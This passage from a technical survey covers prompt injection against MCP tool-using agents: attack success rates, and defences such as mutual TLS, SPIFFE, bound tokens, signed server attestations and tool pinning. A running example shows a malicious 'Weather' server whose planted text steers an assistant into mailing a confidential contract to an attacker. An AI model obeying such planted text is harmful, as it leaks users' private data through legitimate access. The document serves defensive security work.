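An agent's final answer is weak evidence of what the agent did, since it may omit or misdescribe a call. *MCP Pitfall Lab* therefore uses the recorded messages instead of the agent's account. It counts an attack as successful only if private data reached the attacker or an unauthorised action took place, and the record links that outcome to the hostile input.

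Under this stricter rule, 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs succeeded. The runs used four older OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency contained deliberate flaws, such as accepting any recipient, so the rates apply to carelessly written servers.

Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of runs, malicious servers in 34.5% and instructions hidden in images in 38.7%. This order may depend on the model and the task, since Invariant Labs had found descriptions easier to exploit than tool results in its WhatsApp experiments. Prompts that combined several hostile cues or steps succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for prompts with one, probably because each added step can fail.

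*MCPShield* reports a far higher rate. About 90% of attacks succeeded against its undefended agents, which resisted an average of only 10.05% across 76 malicious servers and six models. In many of those attacks, though, the harm happened inside the malicious server's own code once the agent called it, so the agent could avoid it only by refusing to use a tool that looked normal. The figure therefore measures how readily agents trust a malicious server rather than how often they misuse a legitimate one.

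### Current models

AI companies test their models against prompt injection before release and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. These tests mostly involve web pages, code and desktop software rather than several MCP servers, so they are only indirect evidence about the firm's assistant. They do show that models have become considerably more resistant since 2024.

Anthropic publishes the most detail. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, and according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against it as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model had similar or better results than Opus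 5 on every prompt injection test but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. By November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, so even the summer's figures are for models that have newer successors.

The security vendor NeuralTrust reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the June 2026 system card. The model scored a perfect 1.000 on attacks through connectors, OpenAI's ready-made links to other services, but 0.910 on attacks through function calls, the general way developers give a model tools. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about 9% of the function-call attacks succeeded. A firm that builds its own host probably has a setup closer to the one in the function-calling test. These scores are no longer current, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer model.

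Google has disclosed less. Its Gemini 3 model card reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat. Readers cannot compare the three companies' models from such documents, because each company chose its own attacks and scoring method.

Even within one company's tests, the setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded with Anthropic's additional safeguards off, and 0.5% with them on. For Opus 4.6, SuperAlign lists a success rate of zero against a restricted coding agent even after 200 attempts, but 17.8% on a single attempt against an agent that operated a computer through its screen.

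Success rates also depend on the attacker's methods. Developers may already have trained a model to refuse the attacks in a fixed, known set, whereas an adaptive attacker changes the text after each failure. A low success rate is therefore much stronger evidence of resistance when the attacker is adaptive. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time with Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time with Opus 4.8.

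### Small rates over many attempts

A malicious server rarely has to succeed on its first try. Each time the host loads Weather's tool description into the context of a new conversation, the attack has another chance to work.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of any other. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

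1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Take *p* = 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, purely as an illustration:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% |
| 500 | 91.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

If a hundred employees each start ten conversations, Weather gets its thousand attempts. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. A single strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts success rates of 38.2% after ten attempts and 99.2% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

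Some situations are probably much easier to exploit than others. If 37% of the test cases were immune and each attempt on the rest had a 7.5% chance of success, the average for one attempt would still be 4.7%, but the rate of at least one success would be 34.1% after ten attempts and 63.0% after a hundred, very close to the measured rates. Other explanations could fit these three numbers equally well. Whenever the chance of success varies between cases, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the chance of at least one success over repeated attempts.

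Weather's attempts would also not be independent, since the employees share a model and often ask for similar things. Text that fails on Monday will often fail again on Tuesday, so the 99.3% is too high for a server that never changes its text. The expected number of successes doesn't depend on independence. If the average rate over the thousand conversations is 0.5%, the firm should still expect five successes, though they may all come from the same kind of request. Weather's operator can also rewrite the text, and loses almost nothing when an attempt fails.

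### Whether better models make external checks unnecessary

External checks need maintenance, sometimes block legitimate calls, and interrupt people's work. If models soon stop following planted text altogether, a firm could reasonably decide that the checks are no longer worth the trouble. The trend gives this argument some support. A line in the system prompt lowered the success rate of cross-server attacks on 2024 models by only 14 points, while some rates have fallen to zero on newer models.

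Attacks can still succeed after a test finds a success rate of zero. If none of 129 scenarios produces a success, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet. Real attacks are not a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the tests missed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

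Some of the best results also depend on checks outside the model. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who attributes an attack success rate of "~0" to the combination of Opus 5, probes that detect prompt injection, and Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. A firm that runs Opus 5 in its own host does not automatically get the probes or Auto Mode. OpenAI has added a mechanism called Safe Url, according to Blockchain News. When Safe Url detects that ChatGPT is about to send conversation data to a third party, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action.

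Better resistance to planted instructions may do little to stop attacks that plant false information. Entity spoofing, which contains no instruction for a model to refuse, succeeded at least 79.5% of the time against every model in TrustShiftProbe. If an employee asks the assistant to write to a client and a hostile server supplies a false address for that client, the agent may send the message to the attacker while doing exactly what the employee asked. A more capable model might notice an odd address, but it would have no reason to question a convincing one. Checking addresses against the firm's own list of client addresses would catch both kinds.

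How much a firm should rely on the model therefore depends on how much harm one failure would do. Good resistance may be enough for an assistant that only looks up public information, but not for one that can send out a client contract, because a single successful attack leaks the contract irreversibly. The external check also has to cover more than the user's permissions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* advises developers to check every tool call against the authenticated user's authorization. That check alone would not stop Weather's theft, because the agent used only rights that the employee had.

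## Certificates on both sides of the connection

A firm can add its first external check when the host connects to a tool server, before the model calls any tools. With TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses, normally only the server presents a certificate, and the client identifies itself later, for example with an access token. In mutual TLS, both sides prove their identity with certificates.

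A certificate links a name to a public key and carries a certificate authority's signature. The certificate's owner keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to make signatures, which anyone with the public key can check but not forge. Each party chooses in advance which authorities it accepts, and those authorities' public keys form its trust root.

### The handshake between the assistant and Mail

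Suppose the firm runs its own certificate authority, which has issued one certificate to the assistant's host and another to Mail. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published the current rules for the exchange in July 2026 as *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a minor update that still works with older TLS 1.3 software. The exchange, called a handshake, goes as follows:

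1. The host sends Mail a random number and a temporary public key.
2. Mail replies with a random number and a temporary public key of its own. Both sides calculate the same secret from the temporary keys and encrypt everything that follows. Mail also asks for the host's certificate.
3. Mail sends its certificate, along with a signature that it makes with its private key.
4. The host checks the certificate and the signature, and confirms that the certificate names the server it meant to reach.
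5. The host sends its own certificate and signature.
6. Mail checks both, reads the name in the certificate, and decides whether that client may connect.

Each side also sends a checksum that depends on the shared secret and the earlier messages, which exposes any tampering along the way.

Both signatures have the form Sign(*k*, *c* ‖ *H*(*m*)), where *k* is the signer's private key, *c* is a fixed label that differs between clients and servers, *m* is the handshake so far, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The hash function *H* reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. Because *m* includes both random numbers, an attacker who records a signature from one connection cannot use it in another.

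Authorities often keep their main key offline and sign everyday certificates with an intermediate key. Mail then sends two certificates, its own and the intermediate's. The host checks the signature on Mail's certificate with the intermediate's public key, and the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the main public key, which is already in its trust root. It also checks the dates and whether the intermediate is allowed to sign other certificates. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, advise developers to use an established library for these checks, because mistakes in such code have caused vulnerabilities.

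They also warn that an attacker might obtain a certificate in a client's name from another authority that the server accepts. Mail should therefore accept only client certificates issued by the firm's own authority. The host needs a wider trust root for Weather, whose outside operator probably has a certificate from a public authority, but it has no reason to use that root for Mail.

After the handshake, the host has good evidence that it is connected to Mail, and Mail has good evidence that it is connected to the assistant. Nobody in between can read or change their messages. The handshake doesn't identify the employee using the assistant, so Mail still needs the employee's access token.

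### How a program gets a certificate without a stored secret

If the firm copies the host's private key into a configuration file, anyone who can read the file can pose as the assistant. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that lets running programs obtain certificates without such a file.

A SPIFFE name looks like a web address. The assistant's name could be spiffe://firm.example/assistant. Here, "firm.example" is the trust domain, the group of programs whose certificates share a trust root, and "assistant" is a path that the firm chooses. The name appears in the certificate's "subject alternative name" field. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* specification requires a certificate to contain exactly one such address and the other side to reject a certificate with more.

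SPIRE is software that implements the standard. It has a central server and a helper program on each machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process for a program on a virtual machine that the firm rents from Amazon:

1. The helper obtains an identity document for the machine from Amazon and sends it to the SPIRE server.
2. The server asks Amazon to confirm the document, then issues the helper a certificate of its own.
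3. The assistant's host starts up and asks the helper for a certificate through a local interface, without a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request, and looks up properties of that process such as its user ID or file path.
5. The helper compares these properties with the ones the firm registered for the assistant. If they match, it hands over the certificate and private key.

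The host never needs a starting secret, because Amazon confirms the machine's identity and the operating system confirms the process's. Where no platform can identify the machine, the firm can give the helper a token that works only once.

The certificate is only as reliable as the properties the firm registers. Suppose the firm identifies the assistant by user ID alone, and the host starts a tool server on the same machine under the same ID. That tool server also matches the registration, so it can obtain a certificate in the assistant's name. Registering the program's file path as well would distinguish the two programs, unless both run through the same interpreter, such as Python.

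Anyone can choose any trust domain name because no central registry exists. This is safe as long as each party checks a certificate against the keys for the domain named in the certificate. *SPIFFE Certificate Validator*, part of the documentation for the widely used proxy Envoy, gives the example of a certificate that names foo.com but is signed by envoy.com's authority. Envoy checks the certificate against the trust root for foo.com and rejects it. In the same way, a business partner whose authority the firm accepts could not issue valid certificates in the assistant's name.

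SPIFFE certificates are short-lived, mainly to limit the damage if someone steals a private key. An older edition of SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default life of one hour for a program's certificate and 24 hours for the key that signs it. The helper sends each replacement to the program automatically. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE together with OAuth in production. IETF's March 2026 draft *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* describes how a program can identify itself to an authorization server with its SPIFFE certificate.

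### Tokens that carry a certificate's fingerprint

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. If the employee's token for Mail ends up in a log file, whoever reads the log can use it until it expires.

Campbell and colleagues' standard, RFC 8705, closes this gap by tying the token to the client's certificate. The host requests the token over a mutual TLS connection, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the host's certificate into the token. When the host presents the token, Mail calculates the fingerprint of the certificate on the current connection and compares it with the one in the token. If they differ, Mail must reject the request with the error "invalid_token".

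A thief who copies the token can open a connection to Mail, but only with a different certificate, so the fingerprints do not match. Presenting a copy of the host's certificate also fails, because the thief cannot make the handshake signature without the private key.

For this comparison, it doesn't matter who issued the certificate. Campbell and colleagues allow clients to use self-signed certificates, since the fingerprint alone shows whether the token belongs to the client on the connection. A firm that wants to exclude unknown clients must also check the certificate chain.

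Short-lived certificates make these tokens more work to manage. A new certificate has a new fingerprint, so every token tied to the old one stops working. If certificates last an hour, the host needs new tokens at least every hour. It can usually get them with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential, so the employee does not have to log in again.

### Signing each request with DPoP

Some clients cannot use mutual TLS, including many programs that run inside a web browser. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449) ties the token to a key pair instead of a certificate. The client attaches a fresh signed statement, called a proof, to every request. The proof contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The server checks these details and confirms that the signature comes from the key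 pair the token is tied to.

| | Certificate-bound token | DPoP |
|---|---|---|
| The token is tied to | The client's certificate | The client's public key |
| The client proves it has the private key | Once, when the connection opens | With every request |
| The signature covers | The handshake | The method, address, time, identifier and token hash |
| Mutual TLS | Required | Not required, but the connection must use HTTPS |
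| If a gateway ends the TLS connection | The server needs certificate details from the gateway | The server can check a forwarded proof if the address still matches |

Both methods also protect against a malicious server that receives a token and tries to use it at another server. If a fault in the host sent Mail's token to Weather, Weather could not use it at Mail without the host's private key. An audience check, in which a server refuses tokens meant for another server, separately protects against the same misuse.

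The proof covers little of what matters in a tool call, because the signature leaves out the body of the request, which contains details such as an email's recipient and text. An MCP server typically receives all its calls at one address with the same HTTP method, so the proofs for an email to a colleague and an email that sends out the client contract would differ only in their times and identifiers. Developers can extend the proof to cover the body, but this would only stop somebody from changing the call after the host signed it, and in the Weather attack the call is already harmful when the host signs it.

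Fett and colleagues describe a similar problem in browsers. Malicious code in a web page can make the browser sign proofs with a private key even if it cannot copy the key. They conclude that DPoP most likely has no feasible defence against this and leave the threat out of scope. Weather has even less access, since it runs no code inside the host, but its text can still lead the host to sign a request on its behalf.

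### Why Google's gateway changes methods halfway

A server can check a certificate-bound token only if it knows which certificate the client used. A gateway that inspects requests hides that certificate from the server, because it has to end the client's encrypted connection and open another one to the server. Campbell and colleagues permit this arrangement but do not specify how the gateway should pass on details of the client's certificate.

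Google's Agent Gateway, which is still in preview, uses mutual TLS on one side and DPoP on the other. According to Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*, the steps are:

1. When a customer deploys an agent, Google gives it a SPIFFE name, a certificate and a token tied to that certificate. The token contains an encrypted DPoP proof.
2. The agent connects to the gateway over mutual TLS. Google's access system confirms that the agent is using a certificate-bound token.
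3. The gateway checks whether the agent may use the Google service it wants to reach.
4. The gateway generates another DPoP proof and passes it to that service.
5. The access system confirms that the same private key produced both proofs, then allows the request.

Without the gateway, the agent connects to Google's services directly and mutual TLS is enough.

This differs from the basic DPoP design, where the client signs each request itself. Here Google manages the key, and the gateway produces the proof for the service. The service therefore has to trust the gateway as well as the agent, and an attacker who took over the gateway might be able to produce proofs for requests no agent had made. Customers can also switch off enforcement if their agents need to share tokens, but this removes the protection against one agent using another's token.

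### What certificates stop

If an attacker redirects the host's traffic to a fake Mail server, that server cannot make the signature in step 3 of the handshake because it does not have Mail's private key. The host then disconnects before sending any mail or tokens. Ordinary TLS already provides this protection, but only if the host has the right address, since the owner of a look-alike domain can get a valid certificate for that domain.

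Mutual TLS also protects the server. A program that finds Mail's address on the network cannot connect without a certificate that Mail accepts. This would improve security for the many organisations that run agents on shared API keys, because a copied key works from anywhere. Certificate-bound tokens and DPoP extend the protection to access tokens by preventing a thief from using a stolen token without the matching private key.

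### Harmful calls over a genuine connection

Weather can still steal the contract, because its certificate is genuine. The certificate identifies the server but, unlike a signed clearance document, does not limit what the server may do.

The call that sends out the contract also passes every certificate and token check at Mail. The host is the genuine program on the genuine machine, so SPIRE has given it the right certificate. The employee's token contains the fingerprint of that certificate. If Mail also requires DPoP, the host signs a fresh proof. Weather's text changed what the model wrote, but not the program, its keys or its connections.

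Otsuka and colleagues argue that current methods authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a certificate or token, but don't check its instructions and intentions. They describe a proposal to include a hash of the model's parameters and software version in the agent's identity document. The hash would reveal a swapped or altered model, but not the Weather attack, which leaves the parameters and software unchanged.

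*HAVE* (Sammartino and Pasquini, 2026) describes a system outside the field of language models that accounts for this gap. A central controller tells small programs on a company's machines to test whether known attacks work there. The controller and the programs identify each other with certificates from an internal authority. Each program also has a list of directories it may test, and rejects any request for a file outside them, even from the genuine controller. Sammartino and Pasquini include this list specifically to prevent a confused-deputy attack by a compromised controller. The program resolves links and removes "../" sequences before it checks the path, so these cannot hide a request's real target.

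The equivalent for the assistant would be a limit on recipients or documents that applies to every call, including calls from the genuine host. Certificates help with such limits by establishing each server's identity. A rule that restricts Weather is of little use if another server can impersonate Weather, or if Weather can impersonate Mail.

### Certificates in practice

Many tool servers run on the user's machine. The host starts the server as a separate process and exchanges messages with it through a pipe, a channel the operating system provides between two programs. Mutual TLS does not apply because a pipe has no TLS handshake. Knowing which file the host started does not establish who wrote that file or whether somebody has changed it. A local server can use a certificate when it connects to a service on the internet, but that certificate identifies the server, not the host.

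Remote servers have a different difficulty, because popular clients cannot present a certificate the customer supplies. Zuplo's *mTLS (mutual TLS) authentication for MCP servers* lists Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and VS Code among these clients. Zuplo sells a gateway that works around this limit, so it has an interest in pointing it out, but it cites the clients' own documentation. The firm in the example can use mutual TLS if its developers wrote the host themselves, because the standard MCP SDKs for Go, Python and TypeScript let them add a certificate to the connection.

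ChatGPT presents OpenAI's certificate to MCP servers. The certificate proves that a request comes from OpenAI's systems, but it doesn't identify the customer or the employee. If Mail accepted the certificate alone, anyone who could connect ChatGPT to Mail would gain access, so Mail would still need an access token to identify the person.

MCP gives certificates little support. The July 2026 revision lists ten authorization standards, which include neither RFC 8705 nor DPoP. A server can still require a certificate, but the protocol gives it no way to announce this, so somebody has to configure each client by hand.

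Expired certificates can stop every agent at once. Zuplo points out that the handshake fails before the client has sent any MCP message, so the client reports a general connection error and the reason appears only in the server's TLS log. Replacing certificates automatically prevents most such failures but can cause others. According to the SPIFFE standard, some programs restart when they receive a new certificate, and a service may become unavailable if all its copies restart together. SPIFFE therefore lets the software that distributes certificates stagger the updates.

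A firm sometimes needs to cancel a certificate early, for example after someone steals the private key. The authority can publish a list of revoked certificates, but the list helps only if the other side reads it. Campbell and colleagues let each authorization server decide whether and how to check for revocation. SPIFFE can send these lists to programs along with their certificates, though the lists are optional. Many systems rely mainly on short lifetimes instead, which leaves a stolen key usable until the certificate expires. An open connection may outlast the certificate, because TLS checks the certificate only when the connection starts.

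Revocation also stops a steered agent from doing legitimate work. If the firm discovers the theft of the contract and revokes the assistant's certificate, Mail will refuse all new connections from the assistant, including those for employees' ordinary mail. Disconnecting Weather would remove the source of the planted text and leave Mail working, but the firm would first have to work out that Weather was responsible. The certificates on the connection to Mail don't help with that, because they identify only the assistant and Mail.

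## Signed statements about servers and their tools

The certificate on the connection to Weather proves that the host has reached Weather. It does not show whether anyone at the firm approved Weather as a tool server, what level of sensitive data Weather may receive, or which of its tools the assistant may call. Attestation can supply this information. Someone the firm trusts signs a statement about the server, and the host checks the statement before making any calls.

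Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a system of this kind that the company Enclawed ships in its agent software. Enclawed wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool those servers might offer, such as one that deletes a whole mailbox. TLS confirms that the host reached the right address, and OAuth confirms that the user is allowed to use the server. The signed statement also confirms that the organisation has authorised the server to provide tools, up to a certain level of sensitivity.

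### Eight checks before the first call

The statement is a small file that the server publishes at a fixed address. It contains the server's identity, publisher and version, the sensitivity level the server may handle, the name of a signing key, and a signature. Before signing, the software puts the fields in a fixed order so the signer and the host work on the same bytes.

The host's trust root lists the signing keys it accepts and the levels each key may certify. In the strict edition of Enclawed's software, the host locks this list at startup, so an attacker who later steers the model cannot add a key.

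Suppose the firm has signed a statement that clears Mail for confidential data. The host confirms the following in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The file has the right format, and its list of capabilities includes "mcp-server". A signed statement about some other kind of software fails here.
2. The file names a signing key and contains a signature.
3. The named key is in the host's trust root.
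4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root lets this key vouch for confidential servers.
6. The signature matches the contents of the file.
7. The level in the statement ranks at least as high as the level the host requires for Mail.
8. If the statement lists the network hosts it applies to, Mail's host is one of them.

The fifth check keeps signers within their authority. If a supplier whose key covers only internal data signs a statement that clears a server for confidential data, the host will refuse it even though the signature is mathematically valid. If an attacker raises the level after the statement is signed, the statement fails the sixth check, because the signature covers the level.

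The eighth check is needed because the file is public, so anyone could copy Mail's statement to another server. But the list of hosts is optional, and without it the firm has to rely on something else, such as mutual TLS, to detect a server using a copied statement.

If a check fails, the strict edition blocks the connection, while the open edition issues a warning and the host software may still connect. Both editions record the decision in a log where each entry depends on a hash of the previous one, which exposes later edits.

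The signed statements have no expiry date, although the signing keys can expire. Metere leaves expiry dates for statements and an online way to revoke signing keys to future work. A firm that changes its mind about a server can still remove it from the host's list of servers, which stops all calls to it.

Google publishes no such statement, so Enclawed's software skips the eight checks for Google's servers and relies on its own signed extension, which contains Google's address and the permitted tools. The deployment that motivated the design therefore relies on Enclawed's approval of Google, without anything signed by Google.

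Weather would pass all eight checks if the firm had approved it. The firm wanted forecasts, found a company that sells them, and had no reason to refuse a statement clearing Weather for public data.

### A closed list of tools for each server

In Metere's design, the host keeps a closed list of permitted tool names for each server it admits and looks up the name before every call. If the name is missing, the host refuses the call before anything reaches the network, even if the server advertises the tool and the model tries to call it. The host also rechecks the server's statement at each call. It sends no calls to servers that the firm has not registered, so planted text cannot direct the assistant to a new one.

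Metere's examples of permitted Gmail tools include searching threads and creating drafts. A list limited to these tools would prevent the theft of the contract, since a steered assistant could put the contract in a draft but an employee would have to send it. The assistant also could not send any other mail by itself. If the firm adds the sending tool to Mail's list so that the assistant can send mail, both calls in the theft pass, because the list names tools without limiting recipients or documents.

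### What 27,025 refusals measure

Metere first tested the system against attacks written by a language model, which produced 31 tool names designed to evade the list and 12 invalid statements. The host refused them all and accepted two valid statements. While building these tests, Metere found that an earlier version accepted a valid statement from the wrong network host, and so added the eighth check.

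A larger test used llama3.2, a small language model, to invent attacks in 1,500 rounds for each of the two gates. It generated 47,945 tool names, of which 27,025 were distinct. Among the names, 9,012 contained stray spaces or control characters, 3,469 chained a second command onto a permitted name, and 393 used look-alike or invisible characters. The model also produced 14,378 distinct forged statements. The host refused every name and every forgery, and no refused call reached the network.

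These results follow almost directly from the design. The host compares each tool name with the list character by character, so any name that differs fails. A forged statement needs a signature from a trusted private key to pass, and llama3.2 did not have one. A stronger model would have done no better. The test can still catch programming errors, such as a host that strips spaces before it compares names, but it found none.

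Every attack in the test used a name that was not on the list, whereas the Weather attack uses the correct names of two permitted tools, so the test does not measure how often a malicious server misleads an agent. To measure that, Metere would have had to give an agent real tasks and a hostile server, then count the harmful calls that passed the gate. In a live trial with Gmail, the gate let a permitted tool through and blocked another tool, which shows that it works with a real server but not how often harmful calls get through.

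### AttestMCP's certificates, messages and tags

Maloyan and Namiot found in their experiments that cross-server attacks over MCP succeeded 61.3% of the time, and they tested their own defence, AttestMCP, on agents under attack. AttestMCP adds a certificate that lists what a server may do, such as offer tools or request sampling. In the version of MCP they analysed, servers declared these capabilities themselves. A server that had declared that it offered only readable data could later send sampling requests, and the protocol did not require the host to reject them.

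Each message also carries the server's name, the time, a random number and an HMAC, which is a checksum that only someone with a shared secret key can calculate. The HMAC exposes changes to the message. To stop an attacker from resending an old message, the host rejects messages more than 30 seconds old and stores the last 1,000 random numbers from each server.

Every sampling request carries a tag with the name of the server that sent it. Maloyan and Namiot found that none of the three hosts they looked at, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, showed users which prompts came from a server. The tag will matter less as software stops using sampling, which is deprecated.

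The companies that make hosts, such as Anthropic and Cursor, would issue the certificates and recognise each other's. A commercial server would qualify if its operator proved control of the server's domain name. Weather's operator controls its domain, so Weather could get a certificate.

### The defence results and the isolation setting

With AttestMCP, the overall attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The rate fell from 67.2% to 11.3% for hostile sampling requests, from 52.1% to 14.2% for manipulated tool results, and from 47.8% to 18.4% for hostile text in stored data. AttestMCP added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the host had cached the certificate. A language model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

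For cross-server attacks, the table of results gives a fall from 61.3% to 8.7%. But AttestMCP also controls whether data may pass from one server to another, and Maloyan and Namiot measured three settings for this:

| Isolation between servers | Cross-server attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user before data crosses | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Block all crossings | 8.7% | 61.8% |

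According to its paper, AttestMCP asks the user by default, and with that setting the cross-server attack success rate is 31.7%. The 8.7% in the main results is the rate when all crossings are blocked. A firm using the default setting should therefore expect more than three times the success rate in the main results.

The overall figure of 12.4% probably depends on the same choice. The paper does not give the share of tests that were cross-server attacks, but if it were a quarter, replacing 8.7% with 31.7% would raise the overall rate to about 18%.

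Blocking all crossings prevents about a third of the tasks that agents could otherwise complete. The firm's assistant could no longer find a document in Files and mail it to a colleague, which is much of what employees want from it. Asking the user prevents far fewer tasks, but the 31.7% rate is based on the assumption that users read each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may get used to clicking "Allow", and the real rate would then be higher.

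These results don't show how much the certificates and signed messages contributed, because Maloyan and Namiot did not test them without isolation or report whether their hostile server had a valid certificate. If it had none and the host refused to connect, the fall in attacks would show the benefit of rejecting unapproved servers, which does not help against an approved one like Weather. They also did not test attackers who knew about AttestMCP and tried to get around it.

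Better evidence supports enforcing the isolation rule outside the model. Cross-server attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time when nearly the same rule was in the system prompt, and 31.7% of the time when software enforced it.

### Passports for agents

A server may also need a signed statement about the agent. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an "agent passport" for this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The August 2026 revision expires in February 2027 unless another replaces it.

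A passport lists the agent's name, software version and public key, the issuing authority, an expiry date, and the address of the server where the agent may use it. When the assistant connects to Mail, Mail checks the issuer's signature and follows the chain of issuers to an authority in its own trust root. It then confirms that the passport has not expired and lists Mail's address. A passport for Weather would fail this last test, so the assistant needs a separate one for each server.

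The passport also carries a trust level from 0 to 4, which depends on how the issuer checked the agent. An agent that signs its own passport always gets level 0. Level 2 requires an issuer the server trusts, level 3 adds proof that the passport's holder controls the address, and level 4 adds a security audit and live checks for revocation. The draft gives conflicting rules for level 1. One part allows any issuer, while another reduces a passport to level 0 unless its chain ends at an issuer the server trusts.

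Under MCPS, the agent signs every message in full, together with the time and a random number. This fills a gap in DPoP, whose proofs leave out the body of the request. If the assistant mailed the contract to an outside address, Mail could later prove that the assistant had sent that exact text to that exact recipient. This would give the firm good evidence for an investigation, but the signature would not show that Weather's text had caused the call.

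Mail would also have accepted the message, because the assistant is the agent named in the passport and its key is genuine. Even a level 4 audit took place before the conversation in which Weather steered the assistant.

In the March version of the draft, the two sides exchange passports during MCP's "initialize" handshake, but the July 2026 revision of MCP removed that handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients now include their capabilities in every request, so they could perhaps include a passport there too, but the negotiation would need to be redesigned.

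### Proof of the software that is running

A passport or clearance statement depends on someone's judgement of a program, and the operator may run a different program afterwards. Hardware attestation can help detect this substitution. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change. The processor measures the program's code and signs the result. Anyone can check that signature against the manufacturer's published keys and compare the measurement with that of the approved program.

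*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that uses this method. The agent sends its tool calls to cMCP, which runs in the protected area and allows, blocks or redacts each call according to a written policy. The hardware's statement includes a fingerprint of the policy, so an outsider can confirm which rules were in force. The gateway also signs a record of the tools that ran and the decision on each call. A client of the firm could use these records to check how the assistant handled the client's contract, without relying on the firm's logs.

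cMCP currently attests only the gateway, so the firm cannot yet use it to check what code Weather runs. Its developers plan to extend attestation to the tool server in a later phase. The software is a developer preview, though they have checked real statements from AMD and Intel processors in commercial clouds.

The signature also doesn't show whether the code or the policy is good. The test server in *MCPShield* that turned malicious between its fifth and fifteenth calls ran the same program throughout. An attestation would have been accurate for every call, and only someone who had read the code would have known that the server would turn malicious. Attestation would be more useful in a case like postmark-mcp, where a new version added a line, because the measurement would no longer match the version that the firm had reviewed.

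Siddique reports that an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems, using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between the memory and the rest of the machine. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that approved software is running.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which most outsiders lack, but a malicious server's operator may own the hardware. If Weather runs on its operator's own machines, the firm should give Weather's attestations little weight. If Weather runs in a large commercial cloud, the operator probably can't reach the hardware, and the firm has to trust the cloud company's staff instead.

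### Changes after admission

Metere's clearance statement covers a server's identity and level but not the definitions of its tools. Weather can pass all eight checks and later send a new description of its forecast tool. The statement remains valid, and the tool's name is still on the closed list. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor, which records each tool under the server's verified identity. Without that identity, the monitor could record an impostor's tools as the normal ones.

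The usual way to detect a change in a tool's definition is to pin the definition. In Sharif's version, a tool's author signs its definition and attaches a hash of the name, description, input schema and author's address. The host stores that hash when it first encounters the tool. If a later definition has a different hash, the host can alert the user, reject the tool or accept the change. The draft recommends an alert at trust levels 1 and 2 and rejection at levels 3 and 4.

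Pinning would have exposed the switch in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. The host would have stored the hash of the harmless fact-of-the-day description, and the hash of the new description would not have matched it when the server restarted. This helps only if the host compares the hashes before it adds the new description to the model's context.

A signature on the definition lets a host detect a change made by an intruder who broke into Weather's server but did not get the author's signing key, even if the host has never seen the tool. If the author makes the change, the signature is valid and only the pin exposes it. Sharif warns that a malicious operator can sign its own poisoned definitions, so hosts should not treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

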